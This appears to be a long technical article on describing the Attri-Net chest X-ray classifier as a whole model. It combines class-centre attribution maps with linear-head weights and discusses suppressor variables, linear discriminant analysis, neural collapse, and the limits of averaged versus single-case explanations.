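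The developer must also choose whether to compute the centres from the training data or from held-out data, which was not used in training. The difference can be large for a network that fits its training data closely. In *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) trained a ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, to recognise 200 species of birds. It correctly classified 100% of the training pictures and 79.1% of the test pictures. Averages over the training pictures would therefore include no misclassified pictures, although the network would misclassify about a fifth of the pictures it is given in use.

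Held-out data better shows how the model will behave on new patients, but held-out sets are often small. CheXpert's official validation set, for example, provided only 66 X-rays with a marked area of cardiomegaly, and a centre computed from 66 maps has a random error of about 12% of the maps' standard deviation. A reasonable compromise is to compute the centres on both the training and held-out sets. If the positive centre is much fainter on the held-out data, the generator has probably learned details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

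### Mean, median and spread

The mean is a better default than the median, although it is more sensitive to extreme maps, such as one from a broken image. The median works poorly for sparse maps because a pixel's median is zero whenever more than half of the maps are blank there. If 30% of the X-rays with a finding carry a text tag and the generator removes it each time, the mean shows the tag at 30% of its usual strength, but the median doesn't show it at all. The median map also lacks the mean map's exact link to the average logit.

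The mean alone doesn't show how much the maps vary. A value of −0.03 can come from a change of −0.03 in every patient, or from a change of −0.3 in one patient out of ten and none in the others. The standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Placing an image of each pixel's standard deviation beside the centre makes this difference visible. Wen and co-authors later dealt with the same problem in face recognition by replacing each class's single centre point with a region, which allows for variation within the class.

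### Classifiers that decide by their centres

Class centres were in use before the centre loss was introduced. A nearest-class-mean classifier computes the average of each class and assigns a new example to the class whose average is closest. Snell and colleagues (2017) built on this idea with prototypical networks. They train a network to place examples of the same class close together, and use the mean of each class as its prototype. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* that this works well when a classifier has to handle classes it didn't meet in training, because a few examples are enough to compute a new prototype.

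In these classifiers the centre makes the decision. For a representation $f$ and two classes with centres $v^{+}$ and $v^{-}$, the difference between the squared distances is

$$\lVert f - v^{-} \rVert^2 - \lVert f - v^{+} \rVert^2 = 2\,(v^{+} - v^{-}) \cdot f + \lVert v^{-} \rVert^2 - \lVert v^{+} \rVert^2$$

The result is positive when $f$ is closer to the positive centre. The right-hand side is a linear head whose weights are twice the difference between the centres, so the centres alone are enough to describe the decision.

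Attri-Net learns its weights from the classification loss, separately from the centres. The centres influence the generator during training through the centre loss, but afterwards they only summarise its maps, so deleting all ten would not change any prediction. Attri-Net's maps and weights are inherently interpretable, but the centres are only so to the extent that they are accurate averages of the maps.

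Training separate weights can reduce or remove the influence of features that vary widely between patients for reasons unrelated to the disease, whereas a distance counts every feature equally. *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025) likewise describes prototype-based classifiers as naturally interpretable but often poor at finding the best boundary between classes in complex cases.

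### One centre or several

A single average can hide subgroups within a class, such as patients with fluid around the left lung and patients with fluid around the right. A developer can instead compute several centres for each class with k-means, a standard method that divides the class's examples into $k$ clusters. The method starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns every example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. With $k = 1$, the result is the class mean.

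Gautam and colleagues' KMEx (K-Means Explainer) uses k-means to turn a trained black-box classifier into one that decides by prototypes. They keep the network that computes the representation and run k-means separately on each class's training examples to find its prototypes. They then discard the linear head and give each new input the class of its nearest prototype. Because a representation is a list of numbers (512 for a ResNet34) with no obvious way to display it as an image, they illustrate each prototype with the training images closest to it.

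KMEx was designed to avoid the complex architectures and computationally intensive training that existing prototype models need. In the experiments, most of those models also had prototypes that the classifier never used in any prediction, so a person reading the explanation would see concepts that played no role. KMEx doesn't require retraining the network, and it matched the accuracy of the original classifiers in the experiments. But it produces a new classifier that computes predictions differently, so its prototypes explain the new classifier exactly and the original only as far as the two agree.

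A developer who wants to describe Attri-Net should therefore adopt the clustering but keep the linear head. It makes sense to cluster the 10×10 grids, since the head uses these values, and then average the full-size maps within each cluster. The developer should report each cluster's size with its centre. K-means divides a group into as many clusters as the developer asks for, even if the patients are all alike, and different starting points can give different clusters. The developer can still recover the class mean by averaging the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size.

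### Weights as prototypes

In a standard image classifier with several classes, the linear head has a list of weights for each class, with one weight for each entry of the representation. A class's logit is high when the representation points in a similar direction to its weights, so each list acts as a built-in prototype. Boubekki and Clemmensen tested whether these weights already show what a typical example of the class looks like, which would make computing centres unnecessary.

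They used cosine similarity to measure how well these prototypes match the data on handwritten digits (MNIST), photos of ten kinds of objects (STL10) and the bird pictures (CUB-200). Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Each cell of the table gives a prototype's average similarity to examples of its own class, then to all other examples.

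| Prototypes | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the linear head | 0.48 / −0.05 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
| One k-means centre per class | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.47 |
| Five k-means centres per class | 0.83 / 0.30 | 0.84 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.45 |

A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the weights point well away from the examples of their own class. The class means are much closer to those examples. Boubekki and Clemmensen describe the k-means values as "nearly 1", which is too strong for 0.79. Replacing the linear head with five k-means centres per class lowered test accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points.

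The weights are still good at telling classes apart. They are more similar to their own class than to the others by 0.53 on MNIST, 0.50 on STL10 and 0.51 on CUB-200, compared with 0.56, 0.37 and 0.46 for the class means. They represent the data badly because they are trained only to separate the classes. Suppose one class is centred at (10, 1) and the other at (10, −1). The first feature is the same for both, so the best weights for the first class point in the direction (0, 1). These weights separate the two classes perfectly, but their cosine similarity to the centre of the first class is only 0.1.

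The same thing can happen with X-rays and models like Attri-Net, though Boubekki and Clemmensen didn't study either. If the generator slightly darkens the border of every image, with or without the finding, both centres will show a dark border, but the weights there can still be zero.

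## Reading the centres and the weights together

The centres alone would make that dark border look important, and the weights alone could do the same for a region where the maps are always blank. Multiplying the two solves both problems. Each product is the amount a region adds to the difference between the model's average logits for patients with and without a finding.

### Splitting the gap between two mean logits

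For one finding, let $f_j(x)$ be the average of the attribution map over cell $j$ of the grid, so that the logit is $z(x) = b + \sum_j w_j f_j(x)$. The mean logit of the $N^{+}$ X-rays with the finding is

$$\bar z^{+} = \frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{x:\,y=1}\Big(b + \sum_j w_j f_j(x)\Big) = b + \sum_j w_j \Big(\frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{x:\,y=1} f_j(x)\Big) = b + \sum_j w_j v_j^{+}$$

Here $v_j^{+}$ is the average of the positive centre over cell $j$. The second step only changes the order of the additions, which is possible because the weights are the same for every X-ray. Pooling is also an average, so a developer can pool each map and then average over patients, or average first and then pool, and get the same result.

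The same calculation gives the mean logit of the X-rays without the finding. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-} = \sum_j w_j\,(v_j^{+} - v_j^{-})$$

The intercept cancels, so it doesn't matter here whether the software includes one. Each term is one region's contribution to the gap, in the same units as the logit.

Sun and colleagues display the centres and the weights side by side but don't multiply them. Multiplying them by eye is difficult, especially because evidence for a finding in Attri-Net's original maps is a negative value times a negative weight. A developer can instead print the products as a 10×10 grid whose cells add up to the gap.

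The calculation works for any group of X-rays, not just the two classes. One such group is the false alarms, the X-rays of healthy patients whom the model labels as ill. Subtracting the negative centre from their average map and multiplying the difference by the weights shows which regions raise their logits.

### An example with four regions

Suppose a cardiomegaly model has only four regions. The table's values have their signs flipped, so a higher value means the map shows more to remove.

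| Region | Weight | Negative centre | Positive centre | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Lung base | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Text tag | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ribs | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean logit | | 0 | 3.3 | | 3.3 |

The text tag supplies 1.5 of the gap of 3.3, or 45%, almost as much as the heart.

The weights alone can't show how often each feature affects a prediction. Someone who saw only the weights would rightly suspect the tag, but would also conclude that it matters most and that the ribs matter as much as the lung base. If the tag had a value of 1 in 2% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly and 0 in all others, its weight could still be 3, but it would add only 0.06 to the gap.

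Someone who saw only the centres would notice the tag but rank it well below the heart (0.5 against 0.8). They also couldn't tell whether the head uses the tag. If the tag's weight were 0, the centres would be the same but the gap would be 1.8, nearly all of it from the heart. The positive centre alone is even more misleading, because the ribs and the lung base both have a value of 0.3 there. The ribs lower both mean logits by 0.3, so they add nothing to the gap.

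### Where the sum stops being exact

The identity holds for logits but not for probabilities, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Suppose half of the patients with cardiomegaly have a tag with a value of 1, the other half have no tag, and they are otherwise identical. Their logits are 4.8 and 1.8, and their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.86, with a mean of about 0.93. The sigmoid of the mean logit is higher, at 0.96. A developer therefore has to compute the mean probability from the individual X-rays, and can't divide it among the regions by simple multiplication.

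The centre also has to be the true mean. If a learned centre shows the tag at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the tag's share falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Errors matter most in regions with large weights, which are also the ones a developer most needs to check. Recomputing the centres from the finished model removes this problem.

Enlarging the weights to the size of the X-ray can introduce another error. To explain single images, Sun and colleagues multiply the full-size map by an enlarged weight grid, and describe this as equivalent to the multiplication inside the classifier. Apart from a division by 1,024, that is true if the software copies each weight to all 1,024 pixels of its cell. Many image programs instead blend neighbouring values to avoid visible squares. At the border between a cell with a weight of 8 and one with a weight of 0, the blended weight is about 4. If all the change in the cell with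 a weight of 8 lies along that border, the picture shows only about half of what the cell adds to the logit.

Sun and colleagues also keep only the positive products in those explanations. This makes sense for a picture of the evidence for a disease, but a grid for the whole model must also include the negative products, or its entries won't add up to the gap.

### The threshold is part of the description

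The mean logits don't show which patients get a "yes", because that also depends on the threshold. Attri-Net chooses the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation set, which is equivalent to maximising the Youden index. To compare a threshold $t$ with the mean logits, a developer has to convert it to a logit, $\ln\big(t/(1-t)\big)$.

In the four-region example, an otherwise average patient has a logit of 1.8 with cardiomegaly but no tag, and 3 with a tag but no cardiomegaly. The table shows the model's predictions at three thresholds.

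| Threshold (probability) | Threshold (logit) | Cardiomegaly, no tag | No cardiomegaly, tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | no | yes |
| 0.96 | 3.18 | no | no |

At a threshold of 0.90, the model gets both patients wrong, and its answer depends only on the tag. The weights and centres are the same in all three rows. If the validation X-rays have the same tags as the training X-rays, the tags raise the logits of many patients with cardiomegaly, so the best threshold on the validation set may be too high for a hospital that prints no tags.

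The gap also doesn't measure how well the model separates the two groups, because that depends on how much the logits vary within each group. If the logits in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 3.3 gives an AUC of 0.99. With a standard deviation of 5, the same gap gives 0.68. A region can therefore improve the model by reducing this variation, even if it adds nothing to the gap.

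### Regions that cancel noise

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they used linear classifiers to read brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn against treating a large weight as a sign that a brain region is involved in a task. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

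The weights form a filter, which specifies how to combine the measurements to extract a signal. A pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. A filter has to both amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and you can't tell from a single weight which of these it does.

A small example makes the difference clear. Let $s$ be the class, either +1 or −1, and let $n$ be noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier has two features:

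$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The weights (1, −1) give $x_1 - x_2 = s$, which is always right. For example, if $s = -1$ and $n = 3$, then $x_1 = 2$, which looks like the positive class, but subtracting $x_2 = 3$ gives −1.

The positive centre is (1, 0) and the negative centre is (−1, 0). The gap is $1 \times 2 + (-1) \times 0 = 2$, and all of it comes from $x_1$. A developer who saw only these products might delete $x_2$ as useless. The classifier would then rely on the sign of $x_1$, which gives the wrong class whenever the noise pushes $x_1$ more than 1 towards the other class. Accuracy would fall from 100% to about 69%.

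The gap would still be 2 after the deletion, but the standard deviation of the logit within each class would rise from 0 to 2.

The class centres fit neatly into this distinction, because the difference between them is a pattern. If a share $\pi$ of the X-rays has the finding, the covariance between a feature and the label $y$ is

$$\text{Cov}(f_j, y) = \pi(1-\pi)\,(v_j^{+} - v_j^{-})$$

Haufe and colleagues recommend turning a filter into a pattern by taking the covariance of each feature with the classifier's output instead of with the label. For a linear model fitted by least squares, both versions give the same pattern up to a constant factor. In the example, the covariance with the output is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Brain researchers still use this conversion. For instance, *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* applies it to a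 classifier of magnetic brain recordings before mapping where the information lies.

Showing the centres next to the weights therefore gives the reader both the pattern and the filter. The product alone loses some of this information, because it is zero for $x_2$ even though the weight is not.

### Does a noise-cancelling region count as important?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should highlight a feature like $x_2$, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the target, and that influencing the model's decision is not enough. By that standard, the zero for $x_2$ is correct. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model becomes when one feature is shuffled among the examples, can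 give a different answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance assigns importance to the suppressor in a similar two-feature problem, while the pattern does not.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) make Haufe's earlier argument more general in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They point out that the same weights can cancel noise in one dataset and combine independent evidence in another. For example, suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may need to correct for age and give it a weight, although age doesn't predict the disease. They conclude that even a simple linear model has no single correct interpretation unless the reader knows how its training data arose.

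This is a strong argument against using weights to learn about a disease, but a less convincing reason to ignore suppressors when checking a model. A classifier that needs $x_2$ to cancel noise in $x_1$ can fail at a hospital where the noise in the two features no longer matches, for example because the hospital uses a different X-ray machine. The developer needs to know about this dependence even though $x_2$ carries no information about the disease.

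The ribs in the four-region example could be such a case. Suppose a brighter exposure raises the values for the heart and the ribs by the same amount $e$. The logit then changes by $2e - e = e$, whereas it would change by $2e$ without the ribs. The ribs would therefore halve the effect of exposure on the logit, although their share of the gap is 0.

A cell with a large weight but almost no difference between the centres is therefore worth investigating. The developer can replace the cell's values with their average over all X-rays and measure the AUC again. Testing all 100 cells this way takes little compute, because it uses the stored 10×10 grids and doesn't require running the generator again. The developer should also test neighbouring cells together, because one may partly make up for the loss of another.

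Attri-Net may need fewer noise-cancelling cells than a classifier of brain recordings. Its features come from a trained generator, which can correct for exposure before it draws the map, and the L1 penalty discourages changes that only cancel others. But the classification loss rewards any change that makes the classes easier to separate, and Sun and colleagues did not test for such cells.

### How the centres and the weights are related

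Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that goes back to the statistician R. A. Fisher in 1936, gives a formula that connects the two. It assumes that the features of both classes follow normal distributions with different centres but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This matrix contains the variance of each feature within a class and the covariance of each pair. Under these assumptions, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities is

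$$-\tfrac12 (f - v^{+})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f - v^{+}) + \tfrac12 (f - v^{-})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f - v^{-}) = (v^{+} - v^{-})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1} f + \text{constant}$$

The squared terms in $f$ cancel because both classes have the same $\Sigma$. What remains is a linear head with the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(v^{+} - v^{-})$$

If the features don't vary together within a class, each weight is the difference between the centres divided by the feature's variance. A feature with the same value in both centres gets no weight, and every other weight has the same sign as its difference. Of two features with the same difference, the one that varies less gets more weight.

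Correlations change this. In one of their examples, Haufe and colleagues place the class centres at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and choose the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The LDA weights are then proportional to (1, 2). The second feature has the same average in both classes but gets twice the weight of the first. Using the second feature reduces the error rate from about 7% to 1%.

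A feature's weight can even have the opposite sign to the difference between the centres. Take two features with a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 within each class, and differences of 1 and 0.5 between the centres. The LDA weights are 1.67 and −0.83, so the shares in the gap are 1.67 and −0.42. Despite its negative share, the second feature raises accuracy from 69% to 71%, because its negative weight removes more noise than signal.

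LDA also helps us judge how large a gap is. With LDA weights, the variance of the logit within each class equals the gap, so a gap of 3.3 implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 and an AUC of about 0.90.

The formula is only an approximation for Attri-Net. Its maps contain many values close to zero, so they don't follow a normal distribution, and logistic regression finds its weights without computing a covariance matrix. But the formula explains why the summary needs both the centres and the weights. The centres don't show how the cells vary together. The covariance matrix would show this, but for 100 cells it has 5,050 different entries, which is too many to read. The 100 weights show the combined effect of these entries on the decision.

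### Neural collapse: when the weights repeat the centres

In some networks, the weights and centres contain almost the same information. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of network and seven datasets with equal numbers of examples per class. They continued training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

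- The representations of the training examples in each class move together until they almost coincide with the class mean.
- After subtracting the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are equally far apart, at the largest angle possible. With two classes, they point in opposite directions.
- The weights for each class point in the same direction as its centred class mean.
- The network chooses the class with the nearest mean.

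The LDA formula helps explain the third change. The weights differ from the centres mainly because they correct for variation within the classes, and this correction is unnecessary once the variation disappears. Papyan and colleagues prove a version of this for a head trained with squared error. If the examples have collapsed to their class means and the means have the symmetrical arrangement, the best weights are proportional to the centred means.

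Neural collapse concerns class means from which the overall mean has been subtracted. Boubekki and Clemmensen compared the weights with the original representations, so their cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between a class's weights and its own examples does not necessarily contradict neural collapse. In the earlier example with centres at (10, 1) and (10, −1), the overall mean is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first matches the weights (0, 1) exactly. For a yes-or-no finding, taking the difference between the two centres also removes the shared part.

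If an Attri-Net head were fully aligned with the difference between its centres, each region's share of the gap would be proportional to the square of the difference in that region. Every region with a nonzero weight would also differ between the centres, so comparing them would reveal any region the head uses to cancel noise. The centres alone would nearly be enough to describe the head. Neural collapse wouldn't make the features any easier to interpret, though.

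### When neural collapse occurs

A network can fit its training data perfectly without neural collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, found in more than 3,900 training runs that two choices strongly affect whether collapse emerges: the optimiser, which is the rule that updates the weights, and weight decay, which repeatedly shrinks the weights towards zero. Some optimisers include this shrinkage in the gradient (coupled), while others apply it to the weights separately (decoupled).

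The table shows their results for a small network trained on pictures of clothing. They scaled the weights and the centred means to the same total length and measured the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two are identical, and 1.41 means they are at right angles. The cosine similarities follow from these distances.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
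| SGD | coupled | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| SGDW | decoupled | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Signum | coupled | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| SignumW | decoupled | 1.40 | 0.02 |

All six networks made almost no errors on the training data, yet the alignment between their weights and centres ranged from nearly perfect to none. Zhao and colleagues also found that weight decay was necessary for neural collapse in training runs of realistic length. Attri-Net uses Adam, and Sun and colleagues list no weight decay in their training settings, so there is little reason to assume that its weights and centres align.

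Neural collapse also mainly describes the training data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the representations of test images don't collapse in the same way, which is another reason to compute the centres on held-out data too. The paper also reports that stronger collapse on the training data can go with worse performance on new data, although Papyan and colleagues had found small gains in test accuracy in most of their networks as training continued.

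Replacing the head of a collapsed network can undo the alignment between centres and weights. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that developers often freeze a network and fit a new linear head, which has its own intercepts and no limit on the size of its weights. A developer who does this should compare the centres with the new head's weights.

### Several findings at once

Multi-label training complicates this further. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) extends the theory to a network with one shared representation, trained on the sum of an ordinary classification loss for each label present. Images with a single label collapse as before, and the mean for images with two labels is a scaled average of the two single-label means. For X-rays, the mean for patients with both cardiomegaly and edema would therefore point halfway between the directions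 for patients with only one of the two.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* that the simple average holds only when labels are balanced. When some labels are more common than others, the means for combinations are weighted mixtures that depend on how often each label occurs. Their guarantees also weaken when two labels rarely occur apart. If two findings always occur together, the network has no examples from which to learn the difference. Ma and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, but chest X-ray labels are both imbalanced and correlated.

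Neither result applies directly to Attri-Net, because its five findings don't share a set of features in which their means could form a symmetric arrangement. The closest theory is the two-class case, which *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) covers for shallow networks. It assumes that inputs from the same class point in similar directions and inputs from different classes don't. X-rays are far from meeting this assumption, because two patients' X-rays look much alike even when only one of them has edema.

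Two features of Attri-Net's training favour alignment. The equal batches remove the imbalance within each yes-or-no question, and the centre loss reduces variation within each class. The centre loss's effect may be small, though, since it hardly changed the maps in the ablation.

A developer can measure the alignment instead of relying on theory, by computing the cosine similarity between a finding's 100 weights and the 100 differences between its pooled centres. The similarity is 0.88 in the four-region example and 0.71 in the noise-cancelling example. Even a fairly high similarity can hide an important exception. In the four-region example, the ribs have a weight of −1 and no difference between the centres, but including them lowers the similarity only from 0.91 to 0.88.

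## Comparing the whole-model view with explanations of single predictions

To explain a single prediction, Attri-Net multiplies the same weights by one patient's attribution map instead of the class average. Sun and colleagues call the result the weighted attribution map and show it to the user with the predicted probability.

### From one X-ray to the class centre

For an X-ray $x$ and a finding $c$, the weighted attribution map is

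$$E_c(x) = U(w^{(c)}) \odot M_c(x)$$

Here $U$ copies each weight to every pixel of its cell, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The pixels of $E_c(x)$ sum to 1,024 times the logit, excluding any intercept.

The weights are the same for every patient, so averaging these maps over the patients with the finding gives

$$\frac{1}{N_c^{+}} \sum_{x:\, y_c = 1} E_c(x) = U(w^{(c)}) \odot v_c^{+}$$

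The right-hand side is the positive centre multiplied by the weights. Averaging the local explanations of all patients with cardiomegaly therefore gives exactly the same image as starting from the true class centre.

This equality does not hold for the clipped maps that users see, $\max(0, E_c(x))$, which keep only the positive products and so leave out the evidence against a finding. Suppose one patient has a region that adds 2 to the logit, and another has the same region plus one that subtracts 2. Their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.50, but their clipped maps look the same. Without an intercept, only negative products can bring a probability below 0.5, so a clipped map cannot show why a patient's probability is very low.

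Clipping also distorts averages. If a region adds 1 to the logit in half of the patients and subtracts 1 in the other half, its average contribution is 0, but the average of the clipped maps shows 0.5. The same can happen within a single cell. Suppose a cell has a weight of −8, and the generator darkens half of its pixels by 0.3 and brightens the other half by 0.3. The products are 2.4 and −2.4, so the cell adds nothing to the logit, but the clipped map shows 2.4 across half of the cell, which looks like strong evidence.

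A better display would show the negative products in a second colour. For averages, the developer should always use the unclipped maps.

### Two patients and their average

In the four-region example, half of the patients with cardiomegaly had a text tag and the other half had none. The table shows the unclipped local explanation for each kind of patient.

| Region | Patient with a tag | Patient without a tag | Average |
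|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Lung base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Text tag | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ribs | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Logit | 4.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

No patient has a logit of 3.3. The tag's average contribution of 1.5 doesn't describe either patient, because the tag supplies more than 60% of the first patient's logit and none of the second's.

The developer can see from the average that the model uses the tag. The second patient's explanation doesn't show this, even though it is completely accurate.

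### What an average can hide

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose X-rays from one hospital have a slightly brighter border than those from another, and the border adds 1 to the logit at the first hospital and subtracts 1 at the second. If both hospitals supply the same number of X-rays, the border's average contribution is 0. But if a patient's predicted probability would otherwise be 0.5, the border raises it to 0.73 at the first hospital and lowers it to 0.27 at the second.

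Rare errors are also hard to see in the class centres. If 5 of 1,000 patients without cardiomegaly have a tag, the tag's value in the negative centre is 0.005. But each of the five has a logit of about 3 and a probability of about 0.95, so at a threshold of 0.90 all five are false alarms.

Some signs of disease appear in different places in different patients. Consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air, can occur almost anywhere in either lung. Suppose the lungs cover 40 cells and each patient has a patch in one of them, which adds 3.2 to the logit. If the patches are spread evenly, each cell contributes an average of 0.08. The 40 cells still add up to 3.2, but the averaged picture shows a faint haze even though each patient had a distinct spot.

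*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from photos of ships. Its heat maps show that a network recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the heat maps highlights only the centre of the image.

### What a single explanation can hide

A single explanation doesn't show how common a pattern is. The developer can't tell from one tagged patient whether the tag affects half the patients or one in a thousand.

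Explanations that look right don't prove that the model avoids shortcuts either. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that some explanations will look valid even if the model relies on a shortcut, because not every image contains the shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.) If a share $q$ of the X-rays has a tag, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen X-rays has one is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one tag, a developer must look at 5 X-rays if half of them are tagged, 14 if a fifth are, and 149 if 2% are. The developer must also notice the tag when it appears.

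### A working procedure

It makes sense to look first at the centres, then at the spread, and then at the individual X-rays farthest from their centre. All three steps can use the stored 10×10 grids.

The developer first multiplies the centres by the weights, which shows the patterns that are common or strong enough to affect the average. The developer then computes the standard deviation of each cell's contribution within each class. A cell with a small average and a large standard deviation may contain opposite effects, a subgroup or a sign of disease that appears in different places.

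Finally, the developer ranks the X-rays by their distance from the centre, measured in contributions to the logit:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{\sum_j \big(w_j f_j(x) - w_j v_j\big)^2}$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of the class centre in cell $j$. With contributions, a large change in a cell with no weight cannot push an X-ray to the top of the list.

The spread and the distance find different problems. In the four-region example, a tag adds 3 to the logit:

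| Share of patients with a tag | Standard deviation of the tag's contribution | Distance, with a tag | Distance, without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.42 | 2.94 | 0.06 |

When half of the patients have a tag, ranking X-rays by distance from the centre is useless because they are all equally far from it, but the standard deviation is large. When only 2% have a tag, the standard deviation is easy to overlook, but the tagged X-rays are at the top of the ranking.

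For each of the top X-rays, the developer should look at the original image, the unclipped weighted map and the counterfactual. Some will be broken images or come from unusual patients. Repeating the procedure for the false alarms and the missed cases can also help, because a pattern that is rare in the whole class may be common among the errors.

### How good are Attri-Net's local explanations?

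The class centre is the average of the maps behind the local explanations, so faults that many of those maps share will usually appear in the centre too. Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net's local explanations with those of the inherently interpretable B-cos ResNet50 and with five post-hoc methods applied to an ordinary ResNet50. They used the two measures from the ablation. Class sensitivity is the share of attribution in a grid of four X-rays that falls on the only one with the finding, and disease sensitivity is the share that falls inside the region marked for the disease.

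The class sensitivity evaluation used 200 grids made from the most confident positive and negative examples. For findings with too few positive examples, the number of grids was limited to the number of correctly predicted positives.

They measured disease sensitivity on the 60% of ChestX-ray8's marked images set aside for evaluation and on the official test sets of the other two collections.

The table shows the results for models trained without guidance. Each cell gives the class sensitivity first and the disease sensitivity second.

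| Method | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 0.684 / 0.207 | 0.951 / 0.158 | 0.862 / 0.075 |
| B-cos ResNet50 | 0.266 / 0.259 | 0.276 / 0.235 | 0.240 / 0.089 |
| Gifsplanation | 0.300 / 0.191 | 0.688 / 0.178 | 0.317 / 0.052 |
| SHAP | 0.351 / 0.219 | 0.434 / 0.278 | 0.306 / 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.254 / 0.103 | 0.229 / 0.122 | 0.252 / 0.031 |
| GradCAM | 0.191 / 0.192 | 0.225 / 0.125 | 0.176 / 0.061 |
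| Guided Backpropagation | 0.303 / 0.175 | 0.263 / 0.176 | 0.267 / 0.047 |

Attri-Net has by far the highest class sensitivity on all three datasets. The best scores among the other methods are 0.351, 0.688 and 0.317, and many of their scores are close to 0.25, the score of a method that spreads attribution evenly over the four X-rays. In the first Attri-Net paper, Sun and colleagues also found that CoDA-Nets, the predecessors of B-cos networks, produced similar-looking explanations for every finding.

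The choice of confident examples probably helps Attri-Net, though. Its logit is the sum of its weighted map, so the most confident positives tend to have the strongest maps and the most confident negatives have little positive evidence. If the clipped map of a confident positive adds up to 6 and those of three confident negatives to 0.2 each, the score is 6/6.6, or 0.91. For less clear patients, with 1.5 for the positive and 0.5 for each negative, it is only 0.50. A method whose heat maps have the same total for every image always scores 0.25, even if each map marks the disease perfectly. The measure shows that Attri-Net's maps separate clear cases well, but it gives little information about borderline patients, for whom a clinician is more likely to need an explanation.

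On disease sensitivity, Attri-Net scores below the best baseline on every dataset. The best baselines are B-cos on CheXpert (0.259), SHAP on ChestX-ray8 (0.278) and B-cos on VinDr-CXR (0.089). On ChestX-ray8, four of the six other methods score higher than Attri-Net. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations substantially outperform all baselines on both measures, but for disease sensitivity this holds only for the models they trained with guidance.

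Disease sensitivity is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of each image is marked. If the marks cover 8% of an X-ray, a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.08. So the scores are not comparable between datasets, and 0.075 on VinDr-CXR may or may not be better than chance.

On ChestX-ray8, the class sensitivity of the five post-hoc methods ranges from 0.225 to 0.688. All five explain the same ResNet50, so the differences come from the methods. A global summary built from post-hoc explanations will therefore depend on which method the developer chose.

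### Choosing representative cases

Developers can also build a global view from local explanations when a model has no readable representation. For example, they can pick a few explanations that together cover the model's behaviour.

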